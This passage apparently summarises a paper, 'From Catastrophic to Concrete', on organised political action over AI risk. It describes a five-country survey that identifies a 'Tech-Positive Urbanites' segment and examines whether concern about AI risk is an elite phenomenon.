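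Organised groups can also work on an issue between elections, when most people aren't paying attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites research that credits nearly 300 interest groups with a measurable effect on American policy since 1945. Both sides of the AI debate can benefit from this, since companies that want light regulation have money and lobbyists, and campaigners for a slowdown have committed volunteers and some well-known scientists.

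The paper's researchers also tried to find the people most likely to act on AI risk. In June 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States, and used a statistical method to sort them into 20 groups with similar attitudes. One promising group, which they named Tech-Positive Urbanites, represents about 20 million people, or roughly 4% of adults in those countries. Its members use AI heavily and worry a great deal about its risks. They are better educated and protest more often than average, and they follow international news.

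The researchers selected the group partly because its members were politically active, so a link between worry and protest is to be expected. But they did not select it for education. If this group is typical of people who act on AI risk, the claim that AI risk is an elite concern describes them much better than it describes people who only worry, since worry about AI in general is more common among people with less education and lower incomes.
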